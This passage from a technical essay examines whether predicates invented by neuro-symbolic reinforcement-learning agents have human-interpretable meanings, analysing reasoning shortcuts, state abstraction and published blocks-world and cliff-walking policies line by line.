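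The amount of freedom this leaves depends on how much of the world the agent sees. Four blocks have only 73 possible arrangements, and Jiang and Luo's action rule gives every action some probability as long as the truth values of the moves add up to less than 1, so an agent may well see most of the 73 during training. In that case, most of the freedom concerns larger worlds. The three-clause version of "above" is correct in every arrangement of four blocks, so reward earned there cannot distinguish it from the recursive version. The two definitions disagree in many of the 37,633 arrangements of seven blocks.

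### Predicates that can trade places

Invented predicates of the same form can also exchange meanings. Suppose a learner has two slots for one-argument predicates, with the same template and the same candidate clauses. One training run might end with this program:

```
inv1(X) ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)
inv2(X) ← top(X), top(X)
move(X,Y) ← inv1(X), inv2(Y)
```

Another run, from different starting weights, might end with this one:

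```
inv1(X) ← top(X), top(X)
inv2(X) ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)
move(X,Y) ← inv2(X), inv1(Y)
```

Both unfold to the same rule:

```
move(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), isFloor(Z), top(Y)
```

In the state where c lies on b, b lies on a, and d stands alone, the blocks on the floor are a and d, and the tops are c and d. Both programs therefore make the same four atoms true: move(a,c), move(a,d), move(d,c) and move(d,d). If the definitions were swapped but the rule for move stayed the same, the true atoms would be move(c,a), move(c,d), move(d,a) and move(d,d), which is a different policy. Swapping the definitions preserves the policy only if the rules change with them. Training adjusts both, so it can produce either program.

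The definitions of k interchangeable predicates can be assigned to their slots in k! ways, all of which give the same policy. In Jiang and Luo's system, only two of the four slots can be exchanged, because only the two for two-argument predicates share a template. Each of those two predicates can also have its arguments reversed, so that "X is on Y" becomes "Y is under X", provided the rules reverse them too. Any policy therefore has up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equivalent versions. In the system by Purgał and colleagues, all slots have the same form, so fifty slots allow 50! assignments, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

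The problem is less serious than these numbers make it look, because a placeholder such as inv1 has no intended meaning and unfolding gives the same result whichever slot holds which definition. Anyone comparing two training runs still has to match predicates by extension instead of by label. Swapping definitions causes real trouble when designers fix the names before training, as with left and right in GRAIL, or when someone reuses a predicate in another program that relies on its old meaning.

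### How little a policy has to distinguish

An agent that only has to act well can ignore many differences between states. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of state abstraction, or ways of treating different states as identical, by what each preserves. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent acting for reward.) The strictest preserves a model of what every action leads to. The other four preserve the value of every action under any policy, the value of every action under an optimal policy, the best action together with its value, or only the best action.

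Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, illustrate three of these with a small grid world. A state consists of a position, X and Y, and two further variables, Color and Counter, which each have d possible values. Two of the four actions do nothing except raise Color or Counter. Raising Color costs the current value of Color plus 1, while raising Counter always costs 1. The abstractions need different variables:

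| What the abstraction preserves | Variables it needs | Growth in number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Value of every action under optimal play | Color, Y, X | proportional to d |
| Best action and its value | Y, X | constant |
| Best action only | X | constant |

Color affects the value of a bad action that an optimal agent never takes. Y affects how much reward the best action brings, but not which action is best. A model of this world would need to make at least the distinctions in the first row, whereas a policy needs only X. Walsh and colleagues add that the theory applies to any way of describing the states, including logical descriptions.

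Planning or learning action values with the coarsest abstraction can lead to a suboptimal policy. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly for a policy may still work. Policy-gradient training of rule-based agents is such a method. Jiang and Luo's agent does estimate values, but it uses a separate neural network to do so, so the agent's invented predicates need not carry any information about value.

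A person asked to describe the grid world would probably mention both coordinates and the colour. An invented predicate in a perfect policy could ignore two of these three features, though a learned predicate may distinguish more than the policy needs. A coarse predicate may also have a good name, such as "left of the wall". The theory gives a reason to expect predicates that group things by what to do about them, which people sometimes do as well.

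### Reasoning shortcuts

The most developed theory of when training fixes meanings comes from supervised learning. It covers systems in which a neural network recognises concepts in an input and logical rules derive a label from them. The training data contain the correct labels but not the concepts. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the system gets the labels right using concepts with unintended meanings.

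*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example with handwritten digits. The network reads each image separately, and a fixed rule adds the two numbers. The two training examples are images of 4 and 5 with the label 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the label 5. A network that reads the digits correctly fits both, but so does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten readings of the first pair and six of the second give the right sums, so 60 combined readings fit the data, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

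Two more examples eliminate all 59. The first gives two images of 5 the label 10, so the network must read 5 correctly. The second gives a 5 and a 3 the label 8, so it must also read 3 correctly, and the original examples then determine how it reads 4 and 2.

The general count works the same way. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. Then

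```
shortcuts = (number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g)
             for every g in the training data) − 1
```

The 1 stands for the intended mapping. There are four ways to lower the count: stricter rules, more varied data, a training objective that penalises some mappings, or a network that can learn fewer of them.

Restricting the network can greatly reduce the number of mappings that fit the training data. Suppose the inputs are pictures of two bits, and the label is whether the bits differ. If the network can read the pair as a whole, 16 mappings fit, even when the training data contain all four combinations. If it must use the same classifier for both bits, only two fit, the correct one and a shortcut that swaps 0 and 1. More data cannot remove this shortcut, because swapping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. If the label is instead the sum of the bits, no shortcut remains,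 because the swap would change a sum of 0 to 2.

Wang and colleagues proved a condition in 2023 that explains this example. When one classifier reads all k parts of an input, the rule must give different labels to inputs whose parts are all the same, such as (0,0) and (1,1). "Sum" meets this condition, but "differ" does not. If the training data also cover such inputs, low label error guarantees low concept error. The guarantee is weak because the bound on concept error grows with the k-th root of the label error, so for two digits a label error of 1% may go with a concept error on the order of 10%.

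In the general case, a theorem shows that if the count of shortcuts is zero, every system that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts. It assumes that each input determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that hedging between two concepts with different labels never improves the fit.

A logic solver can check whether a task meets the condition. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and describes a program that searches exhaustively for unintended mappings. Checking only whether pairs of concepts can be swapped can miss some of these mappings. In rock-paper-scissors, calling rock "paper", paper "scissors" and scissors "rock" preserves the outcome of every game, although swapping just two of the names does not.

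No one has a complete account of when rules fix their concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) reports that earlier work named this as its most pressing open question, apart from the simple case where the rules have no symmetry. Even measurements of symmetry depend on the definition used. For a rule from the benchmark CLE4EVR, one definition, extended to cover concepts with different numbers of values, left 90.91% of the pairs of solutions unexplained, while every well-defined alternative left 0%. The extended definition's results depended on the order of entries in a configuration file.

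### When the rules are learned as well

An agent that invents predicates learns its rules and concepts together, so a theory that assumes fixed rules understates the agent's freedom. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this harder case, again with supervised learning. It counts concepts as correct if they match the true ones after reordering and one-to-one renaming of their values, as long as the learned rules undo the changes. The k! exchanges described above would therefore not count as errors.

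Even with this allowance, there are far more shortcuts when the system learns the rule as well as the concepts. In one of their tasks, the system predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if it is learned. The general theorem still applies, so if there are no shortcuts, a system that fits the labels perfectly has learned both the concepts and the rules as intended.

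Bortolotti and colleagues tested this in practice, measuring accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. A standard concept-based model scored 0.99 on its concepts and 1.00 on its rules when it predicted the full sum of two digits, a task that provably has no shortcuts. When the systems tested predicted only whether the sum was odd, they scored at least 0.90 on the labels, but none reached 0.50 on the concepts, and the learned rules did little better than chance. Giving one system the correct rule raised its concept score only to 0.43.

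The same task shows how a shortcut fails in new situations. The researchers trained a model on pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The model can reduce each digit to odd or even and subtract one result from the other. This fits all the training pairs but gives the wrong answer whenever an even digit comes before an odd one. Label accuracy was 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on these new ones. Training on the correct concepts raised accuracy on the new pairs to 0.40. Adding direct training on the correct rule raised it to 0.97, although the score for the rule was only 0.69.

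Several popular remedies did not improve the concepts or the rules, including making the network reconstruct its input and making it use all concept values about equally often. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, did keep the network from merging different digits into one concept.

These results count against the idea that learning rules and concepts together naturally leads to the intended concepts. They are weaker evidence on whether the learned concepts can be named. "Odd" is an ordinary word, even though the researchers wanted the model to recognise digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* also describes a self-driving car whose "red light" concept responds to red lights and pedestrians. The label is wrong, but "reason to stop" would be a good name for it. Some shortcuts are human concepts under the wrong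 name, and others are reward-fitting constructs or their supervised equivalent.

### From labels to reward

The theorems and experiments concern systems trained on correct labels, so applying them to reinforcement learning is an inference. The basic mechanism clearly carries over, though, with the agent's action probabilities taking the place of the label. Two sets of concepts that give the same probabilities in all visited states also earn the same reward.

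In one respect, reward fixes meanings less firmly than labels do, because a labelled example has one right answer but a state may have several equally good actions. With four scattered blocks, for example, there are 12 equally good first moves. In such states, reward doesn't determine the action, which is what one would use to infer the concepts. The theorem about zero shortcuts also assumes a perfect fit to the training data, but a policy-gradient agent may converge to a policy that is good but not optimal.

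Other differences favour the rule-based agent. It collects its own data and may encounter combinations that a fixed training set would lack. A choice among 25 moves can also provide more information about the concepts behind it than a yes-or-no label. Most importantly, a clause-defined predicate can only have a meaning that its template allows. For one of Jiang and Luo's slots in the stacking task, that leaves 84 candidate definitions, and someone could check them all to see which lead to the same actions. The results on shortcuts therefore apply most directly to predicates computed by valuation functions, and to clause-defined predicates only within the limits of their templates.

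### The case for convergence

A defender of inspectability can accept the equivalence argument but reply that it shows only that alternatives exist. The number of alternatives depends on the learner and its tasks, and both can be chosen to keep it small. One way is through sharing, since a clause applies to all blocks alike. This is much like using one classifier for both bits in the earlier example, which left only one of the 15 shortcuts.

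Training on several tasks with the same concepts is another. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains that this amounts to a single task whose rules must all hold at once. The digit example shows the effect. The images are still 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, but the labels now contain more information:

| What the labels give | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
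| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

Four readings fit the sum and product together, although *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states that only the intended one does. Neither a sum nor a product depends on order, so 4 can trade places with 5, and 2 with 3. Adding the comparison rules out the three unintended readings. A new task helps only if it breaks a symmetry that the old ones share, and someone choosing tasks for an agent can easily overlook such a symmetry.

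For this to work, the tasks must share the predicates themselves. Jiang and Luo reused their templates from task to task, but a template does not determine which definition fills the slot. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues describe a supervised system, Metagol_DF, that does carry predicates over. It solves easy tasks first and adds the solutions, including any invented predicates, to the vocabulary for harder ones. It did substantially better than a version that learned each task alone, because it often reused earlier programs. However, irrelevant predicates hinder learning, and a later system, Forgetgol, discards some predicates. A predicate used in several programs has to fit more situations than one used in a single rule, though it still need not be one that people use.

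The defender can also point to short rules. Most strange concepts take more conditions to define than familiar ones, so a limit of two conditions per clause excludes many of them. But in the experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, the models tended towards concepts and rules simpler than the correct ones, such as "odd" in place of the digit. A preference for short rules may produce coarse predicates that have names, which would support the defender, or coarse predicates that work only for the training task.

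The most ambitious version of the reply is that words such as "obstacle", "above" and "within reach" may have survived partly because they help people act, so an agent that faces similar problems may arrive at similar distinctions. The results on state abstraction fit this idea, since they suggest that a policy needs concepts relevant to action. But people use these words for a huge range of purposes, while a stacking agent has only one, so most of what makes "above" useful to people doesn't affect its reward.

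To support the reply, researchers would need to show that separate training runs learn the same predicates, ignoring swapped labels and reversed arguments. If runs that perform equally well learned different predicates, that would prove that the task does not fix their meaning. Finding the same predicates in every run would be weaker evidence, because all the runs could have learned the same shortcut.

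They would also need a baseline. Many of the 84 candidate definitions in the stacking task have simple English translations, because people chose the words "on", "top" and "floor". To show that reward favours human concepts, the share of learned predicates with a short name would have to exceed the share among randomly chosen candidates. It should also rise as more tasks share the same predicates while the templates stay the same.

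The claim about human language needs a further experiment, in which the reward changes so that a familiar concept is no longer the most useful. For example, an agent might get more reward by treating blocks one and three places above another block alike, and blocks two places above differently. If one of its predicates could take either this meaning or "above", the definition it learns would show whether anything besides reward leads it to the concept people use.

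## Reading published policies line by line

Only a handful of published policies let a reader check invented predicates by hand. Jiang and Luo printed four, for three block tasks and a grid crossing. Zimmer and colleagues printed one for a block task, along with several supervised programs. These are best treated as case reports, which can show that something happens but not how often. The researchers who interpreted the policies had also built the systems and chosen which results to print. Jiang and Luo evaluated only the policy from their first training run, reasoning that performance was stable across random seeds, but runs that perform equally well can still define their predicates differently.

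### Stacking four blocks

The stacking policy has five clauses. The number in front of each is its weight after training:

```
0.964   pred1(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), top(Y)
0.970   pred2(X)   ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)
0.923   pred4(X,Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y,X)
0.960   pred3(X)   ← on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X)
0.903   move(X,Y)  ← pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y)
```

Jiang and Luo write a state as a list of columns, each listed from bottom to top. In the state ((a,b),(c),(d)), b lies on a, while c and d stand alone. The table gives their reading of each clause and what it is true of in that state.

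| Predicate | Jiang and Luo's reading | Extension in ((a,b),(c),(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| pred1(X,Y) | X is any block, and Y has nothing on top of it | any of a, b, c, d with any of b, c, d |
| pred2(X) | X is a block directly on the floor | a, c, d |
| pred4(X,Y) | X is on the floor with nothing above it, and Y is a block | c or d with any of a, b, c, d |
| pred3(X) | X is the top of a column at least two blocks high | b |
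| move(X,Y) | move a free block from the floor to the top of such a column | (c,b), (d,b) |

The entry for pred3 shows how the clauses work. Block b lies on a, so the clause for pred3(b) requires pred1(a,b), which holds because a lies on something and b is a top block. The other three blocks lie on the floor, which lies on nothing, so pred3 is false of them.

Both moves are good ones. Unfolding the policy and dropping one repeated condition gives a single rule:

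```
move(X,Y) ← on(X,V), isFloor(V), top(X),
            on(Y,Z), on(Z,W), top(Y)
```

The first line describes a loose block on the floor, and the second describes the top block of a column of two or more. A person could have written this rule, but the invented predicates that lead to it are less tidy.

Jiang and Luo describe pred1 in words but say that "no meaningful interpretation exists". They seem to mean that it doesn't relate X to Y. Its two conditions, on(X,Z) and top(Y), share no variable, so whether X qualifies doesn't depend on Y. The extension is every block paired with every top block, 12 pairs in this state. In the first version of their paper, they suggest that pred1 only helps other predicates to express longer statements. The clauses support this. pred3 needs three conditions: X lies on Y, Y is a block, and X is a top block. A clause body can hold only two conditions, so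 pred1 combines the last two into one.

pred4 has a different defect. Its second argument only has to be a block, and the rule for move already requires that, because pred3(Y) can't be true of the floor. Deleting Y from pred4 would leave every move unchanged. Jiang and Luo note that a more concise definition would be

```
pred4(X) ← pred2(X), top(X)
```

The slots explain why the agent didn't learn it. There were two slots for one-argument predicates. pred3 uses another invented predicate, which only one of those slots allows, so pred2 must occupy the other. With both slots taken, the idea of a loose block had to go into a two-argument slot. According to Jiang and Luo's first version, the system also discards any candidate whose head contains a variable missing from the body, which rules out pred4(X,Y) ← pred2(X), top(X). The atom pred1(Y,X) avoids this by including Y, and it also requires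 X to be a top block.

Both pred1 and the second argument of pred4 look like template artefacts rather than strange concepts that the reward favoured. They come from the limit of two conditions per clause and from slots of the wrong size, and unfolding the policy removes both.

### Where the stacking rules are silent

Jiang and Luo point out that the policy gives no action when all the blocks are on the floor. In that state no block lies on another, so pred3 is true of nothing and the rules select no move. Every training run begins in this state, so the agent has to act at random until two blocks happen to be stacked and the rules apply.

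The rules also produce no move when no block is loose, as in ((a,b),(d,c)). Of the 73 arrangements of four blocks, 24 are finished columns. The rules produce no move in 13 of the other 49, namely the one with all blocks on the floor and the 12 with two columns of two. In the remaining 36, they produce only moves that bring the column closer to completion.

The printed weights allow a further check, which Jiang and Luo do not make. Ignoring every clause they left out, the value of move(c,b) in ((a,b),(c),(d)) is the product of the weights along its chain of definitions. The weight of pred1 occurs twice:

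```
pred3(b)   = 0.960 × 0.964                  ≈ 0.925
pred4(c,b) = 0.923 × 0.970 × 0.964          ≈ 0.863
move(c,b)  = 0.903 × 0.925 × 0.863          ≈ 0.72
```

move(d,b) has the same value. The two add up to more than 1, so under Jiang and Luo's action rule the agent picks each with a probability of one half and never anything else. With one loose block left, only one move has a positive value, and its probability is 0.72 plus a small share of the remainder, or about 0.73.

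These numbers give an expected score for an agent that follows only the five clauses. From the starting state, 12 of the 25 random actions put one block on another, so the first step takes about 2.1 actions on average. The second step takes exactly one action, and the third takes about 1.5, including the rare mistakes that the agent has to undo. The total is about 4.6 actions, each with a penalty of 0.02, for a score of 0.909. Jiang and Luo measured an average of 0.910 over 500 runs, against an optimum of 0.940. The five clauses, with their weights, therefore account for nearly all of the agent's performance in training, including most of its shortfall from the optimum.

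### Unstacking, and putting one block on another

The first version of the paper also prints the policies for two related tasks. In UNSTACK, the agent starts with a single column and has to spread the blocks over the floor:

```
0.997   pred2(X)  ← on(X,Y), on(Y,Z)
0.987   pred(X)   ← pred2(X), top(X)
0.972   move(X,Y) ← isFloor(Y), pred(X)
```

Here pred2 means "X lies on another block", because only a block can lie on something. pred also requires X to be a top block. In the state ((a,b,c),(d)), pred2 is true of b and c, and pred is true only of c. Both predicates have short names, and neither contains an unnecessary argument or condition.

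In their conference talk, Jiang and Luo explained pred2 as marking blocks "whose height is at least 2" and pred as marking the blocks to be moved. The second name describes what the policy does with the predicate, not what the predicate is true of. The stacking policy shows why this matters. Unfolding its pred3 gives

```
pred3(X) ← on(X,Y), on(Y,Z), top(X)
```

and unfolding pred from UNSTACK gives exactly the same three conditions. In UNSTACK the predicate picks out the block to be moved, whereas in STACK it picks out the place where another block should go. Someone who had learned the name "block to be moved" from the first policy would misread the second. "Top of a column of at least two" fits both.

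The ON task asks for one particular block, a, to end up on another, b. The designers supply the goal as the fact goalOn(a,b), and training starts from ((a,b,c,d)), with a at the bottom. The policy has two clauses for move. The first takes the column apart, with the help of two invented predicates:

```
1.000   pred2(X)  ← on(X,Y), on(Y,Z)
0.947   pred(X,Y) ← isFloor(Y), pred2(X)
1.000   move(X,Y) ← top(X), pred(X,Y)
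```

The second puts a on b:

```
1.000   move(X,Y) ← top(X), goalOn(X,Y)
```

pred2 has the same definition as in UNSTACK. The agreement is some evidence that separately trained agents can settle on the same predicate, since its slot had at least 84 candidates in each task. But the two tasks overlap, because the agent has to unstack the blocks in both, and the given predicates and templates were nearly the same. The result suggests that the task and the vocabulary together can fix a definition. It doesn't show that reward favours concepts with names.

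The other invented predicate counts against that idea. pred(X,Y) means "X lies on another block and Y is the floor". Like pred1 in the stacking policy, it joins two facts with no variable in common. Yet unfolding the first clause for move gives the same rule as the whole UNSTACK policy:

```
move(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), on(Z,W), top(X), isFloor(Y)
```

The UNSTACK and ON agents learned the same behaviour for unstacking but divided it differently. In UNSTACK, the invented predicate combined "lies on another block" with "top block", which is a concept people can name. In ON, it combined "lies on another block" with "the floor", which are unrelated facts. The unfolded rule is the same either way, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer either division. Whether people could name the invented predicate in this case depended on where the learner happened to split a rule that was too long for one clause.

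The second clause for move checks that nothing lies on a but doesn't check that nothing lies on b. In training, b starts directly on top of a, so a becomes free only after the agent has moved b away, normally to an empty place on the floor. Requiring b to be clear would therefore have made almost no difference to the reward. Jiang and Luo mention that the policy handles the state ((b,c,a,d)) less well. Once the agent has moved d to the floor, a is free but c still lies on b. The rules give the impossible move(a,b) a value of 1 and the useful move(a,floor) a value of 0.947, so the agent wastes about half its actions until it happens to choose the useful one.

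Multiplying the weights and calculating the expected score, as for the stacking policy, gives 0.937 for UNSTACK and 0.917 for ON. Jiang and Luo measured 0.937 and 0.915. For all three block tasks, then, the score calculated from the printed clauses is close to the agent's actual score in its training environment.

### Crossing the cliff

In cliff-walking, an agent crosses a grid of five columns and five rows, both numbered from 0 to 4. It starts in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. The squares between them are the cliff, which ends the run with a penalty of 1. The fact current(X,Y) gives the agent's column and row. The other given predicates describe numbers: zero(0), last(4), and succ(X,Y), which is true when Y comes directly after X. The four actions have no arguments:

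```
0.988   pred(X) ← zero(Y), current(X,Z)
0.982   up()    ← current(X,Y), zero(Y)
0.990   right() ← current(X,Y), succ(Z,Y)
0.411   down()  ← current(X,Y), last(X)
0.561   down()  ← pred(X), last(X)
0.653   left()  ← current(X,Y), succ(X,X)
```

The only invented predicate is pred. Its first condition, zero(Y), has no effect because it only requires that some number be zero, which is always true, and Y occurs nowhere else. That leaves current(X,Z), so pred(X) means "X is the agent's current column". The predicate can be given a clear name, but it adds nothing to current, which the designers had already supplied.

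The two clauses for down() are equivalent because both tell the agent to move down when it is in the last column. Their weights add up to 0.972, as one would expect of two candidates competing for a single slot. The weight stayed divided because the two clauses earn almost the same reward. The direct clause had a very slight advantage, since pred has a weight of 0.988 and not 1, but the clause that uses pred still ended up with more weight. A reader who saw only the heaviest clause might conclude that pred plays an important part in the policy, though Jiang and Luo call it unnecessary.

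The clause for left() requires succ(X,X), meaning a number that comes directly after itself. No such number exists, so the clause never applies, and Jiang and Luo conclude that the agent has learned not to move left. A slot can't be left undefined, so an impossible definition was the most direct way for the agent to express this, and succ(Y,Y) would have worked equally well. Jiang and Luo did not print the clauses that hold the remaining third of the weight, which may be split among several impossible definitions.

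The rule for up() can be read simply as "the agent is in the bottom row". The only square in that row where the agent can act is the starting corner, because the others are the cliff and the goal. The agent's experience on this grid therefore doesn't distinguish this reading from "the agent is at the start" or "the agent is in the bottom left corner", which describe when the rule fires equally accurately.

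The policy also has a flaw that affects the score. In the last column, above the bottom row, the conditions for right() and down() both hold. The value of down() is

```
0.561 × 0.988 + 0.411 ≈ 0.965
```

and right() has a value of 0.990, so the agent walks into the wall about half the time. Jiang and Luo mention the collisions and consider them minor in the training environment.

The weights reproduce the measured score less well here than in the block tasks. The action rule spreads any missing value evenly over the four actions. On the printed clauses alone, the agent would therefore fall into the cliff by moving right from the starting square with a probability of about 0.0045, and by moving down from each of the three squares above the cliff with a probability of 0.0025. That is about one fall in 80 runs, or six in 500. A run that ends in a fall scores almost 2 points less than a successful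 one, so six falls would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2. Jiang and Luo report a standard deviation of 0.026 and an average of 0.862, while the printed clauses predict an average of about 0.84. The printed policy describes the agent's route correctly but appears to exaggerate its risk of falling, probably because some of the clauses they left out gave extra support to the correct actions.

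### A block program with negation

The policy that Zimmer and colleagues print is for the same ON task. Their differentiable logic machine can use "not" and "or", which Jiang and Luo's clauses lack. In the main text the policy is one line:

```
Move(a,b) ← (OnGoal(a,b) ∨ IsFloor(b)) ∧ ¬On(a,b) ∧ Top(a)
```

In words, a free block may move to its goal or to the floor, unless it is there already. (Here a and b are variables, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".) The appendix contains the program from which they derived this line:

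```
Pred1(a,b) ← OnGoal(b,a) ∨ IsFloor(a)
Pred2(a,b) ← ¬On(a,b) ∧ Top(a)
Pred3(a,b) ← Pred1(b,a) ∧ Pred2(a,b)
Pred4(a,b) ← Pred1(b,a) ∧ Pred1(b,a)
Move(a,b)  ← Pred3(a,b) ∧ Pred4(a,b)
```

The simplification is correct. Pred4 repeats a single condition and is Pred1 with its arguments reversed. Pred3 already includes that condition, so adding Pred4 in the last line changes nothing and Move is the same as Pred3. Of the four invented predicates, only Pred1 and Pred2 contribute anything.

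The copies appear because the network is much larger than this rule needs. Zimmer and colleagues used four layers with eight new predicates per module, and a finished formula has to pass through the remaining layers to reach the output. Combining a predicate with itself is one way to pass it on unchanged. Zimmer and colleagues accept this redundancy because the architecture has to be large enough for problems whose solution nobody knows in advance, and they note that the copies are easy to remove afterwards.

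Pred2 is true when nothing lies on a and a isn't already on b. Unlike pred1 or pred4 in the stacking policy, it involves a real relation between its two arguments. Every two-argument predicate that Jiang and Luo's agents invented pairs one property of X with another property of Y. The designers supplied all the relations between blocks in these policies.

Pred1 is harder to classify. It is true when a is the floor or the block on which b is supposed to end up. These two cases have little in common except that the agent may put b there. Pred1 could be called "a suitable place for b", but that name only restates what the policy does and doesn't describe the blocks independently of it. Of the predicates in the five policies, Pred1 is the closest to a reward-fitting construct. It also fits the theory of state abstraction, under which we would expect a policy to group things by what to do about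 them. The grouping is easy to understand here because both halves of the definition are given predicates.

Like Jiang and Luo's rule, this one checks that the moving block is free but not that its goal is clear. Two different learners, one with negation and one without, omitted the same condition in the same task, so the cause seems more likely to be what training rewarded than a defect in either method.

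### Supervised programs and added names

Zimmer and colleagues also print programs learned from labelled examples about family trees. These say nothing directly about reward, but they do show how a program can appear more readable than the learner made it. In their notation, IsSon(a,b) means that b is a's son. The learned definition of "grandparent" uses six invented predicates, with names such as IsChild1 and IsGPC1, and the researchers explain that they chose these names "for better legibility". Two of the six are enough for the simplified version:

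```
IsChild(a,b)       ← IsSon(a,b) ∨ IsDaughter(a,b)
IsGPC1(a,b,c)      ← IsChild(c,a) ∧ IsChild(b,c)
IsGrandParent(a,b) ← ∃C, IsGPC1(a,b,C)
```

(∃C means "there is some C".) IsChild is accurate, and IsGPC1 means that c is a's parent and b is c's parent. The other four predicates are copies of these two or of the final answer, sometimes with the arguments reordered. The new names are correct, but reading "IsChild" doesn't test whether anyone could have recognised the concept under the name Pred1. The renaming also introduced a small error. The longer version of the program defines IsChild1 and IsChild2 but refers once to IsChild, which it never defines.

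A second program, for HasFather, kept its placeholder names and contains a surprise. It has eight invented predicates. Writing F for "has a recorded father" and M for "has a recorded mother", the important ones unfold to

```
Pred4 = (F ∧ M) ∨ (F ∨ M) = F ∨ M
Pred5 = M
Pred6 = (F ∨ M) ∧ M       = M
```

The last three definitions pass Pred6 on unchanged, so HasFather, as printed, is true of people who have a mother. Zimmer and colleagues report a 100% success rate on this task for families of 20 and 100 people, and they print the program without comment. The most likely explanation is that everyone in the generated families has either both parents on record or neither, so the two properties always coincide. Each invented predicate is easy to name, but the name HasFather doesn't match what the program computes. A reader can discover this within minutes from the definitions, but not from the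 test score.

Two other programs, for HasSister and IsUncle, can't be checked this way. Both define predicates with two arguments and later use them with three. The IsUncle program also includes a predicate that requires IsMother(a,b) to be both true and false. Since the reported success rate for both tasks is again 100%, the printed text has probably lost some arguments that the trained network had. A later edition of the paper contains the same programs.

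### The count

The five reinforcement-learning policies contain 13 invented predicates. The table gives each one a short, accurate description and a verdict. A predicate that only copies another counts as a template artefact, even if the original has a good name.

| Policy | Predicate | Description | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| STACK | pred1 | X is a block and Y is a top block | Template artefact |
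| STACK | pred2 | stands on the floor | Human relation |
| STACK | pred3 | top of a column of at least two | Human relation |
| STACK | pred4 | X is a loose block on the floor; Y is idle | Human relation with an artefact as second argument |
| UNSTACK | pred2 | lies on another block | Human relation |
| UNSTACK | pred | top of a column of at least two | Human relation |
| ON | pred2 | lies on another block | Human relation |
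| ON | pred | X lies on another block and Y is the floor | Template artefact |
| Cliff-walking | pred | the agent's current column | Template artefact (copy) |
| ON, logic machine | Pred1 | a is the floor or b's goal | Reward-fitting construct |
| ON, logic machine | Pred2 | a is free and not already on b | Human relation |
| ON, logic machine | Pred3 | same as Move | Template artefact (copy) |
| ON, logic machine | Pred4 | same as Pred1, reversed | Template artefact (copy) |

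Of the 13 invented predicates, six are human relations, one is a human relation with an idle argument, five are template artefacts, and one is a reward-fitting construct. Two descriptions occur twice, so the six human relations express only four concepts. The two supervised programs that can be checked contain 14 more invented predicates, of which five are human relations and nine are copies.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. A more generous reader could accept "suitable place for b" and "the agent's current column" as human relations, which would raise the count from six to eight. A stricter reader might reject "free and not already on b" because it only restates the definition. But anyone can work out what each of the 13 predicates means in a few minutes at most. In these policies, most of the predicates without a useful meaning of their own are by-products of the learner's format.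 The count leaves out predicates such as EXPIL's InvP1, which depend on measured positions rather than given relations.

The high share of nameable predicates is weak evidence that reward favours human concepts, because neither Jiang and Luo nor Zimmer and colleagues compared the learned definitions with randomly chosen candidates.

The choice of policies also favours short programs. Zimmer and colleagues' hardest task was a version of the blocks world in which the agent has to copy a target arrangement of numbered blocks. They could extract a working readable policy only by having the system imitate a teacher, not by training on reward alone. That policy took four stacked networks of eight layers each, and their examples do not include it. The policies that people have read line by line have at most four invented predicates each. A program as deep as the blocks-world one would be a much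 better test of whether the predicates stay readable as tasks get harder.

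## Whether the printed rule matches the trained policy

A printed policy describes the agent only if the agent follows it. The scores of Jiang and Luo's block agents suggest that they nearly do, but the weights in the cliff-walking policy are more scattered. Zimmer and colleagues consider scattered weights usual in earlier rule learners, and warn that rules chosen for their high weights may therefore fail to generalise.

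### Policies that work only while the weights are soft

Suppose a selector in a differentiable logic machine scores the places where a loose block could go. It puts a weight of 0.6 on "top of a column of at least two" and 0.4 on "loose block on the floor". If there is a column, its top scores 0.6 and the other loose blocks score 0.4. At the machine's low action temperature, a lead of 0.2 is enough for the agent to choose the column almost every time, which is the right choice. If all the blocks are scattered, nothing scores 0.6, and the agent starts a column on one of the loose blocks, which is also right.

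Extraction keeps only the larger weight. The printed rule becomes "put the block on a column of at least two", which gives no move in the starting state. If the two conditions were joined with "or", both kinds of place would count as equally good and the agent would sometimes start a second column. The soft weights rank a column first, with a loose block as the fallback. Crisp logic can express this ranking only by adding the condition "if there is no column yet", which the network may have no room for or may never learn.

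Zimmer and colleagues argue that some of the best solutions may lie between the crisp programs and match none of them. Ordinary training may therefore solve a task completely without producing a policy that can be printed as a crisp program.

### Pushing each selector to a choice

Their remedy changes the training in three ways. The first is to add noise to the softmax that sets a selector's weights:

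```
w[P] = exp( (θ[P] + G[P]) / τ ) / Σ exp( (θ[P′] + G[P′]) / τ )
```

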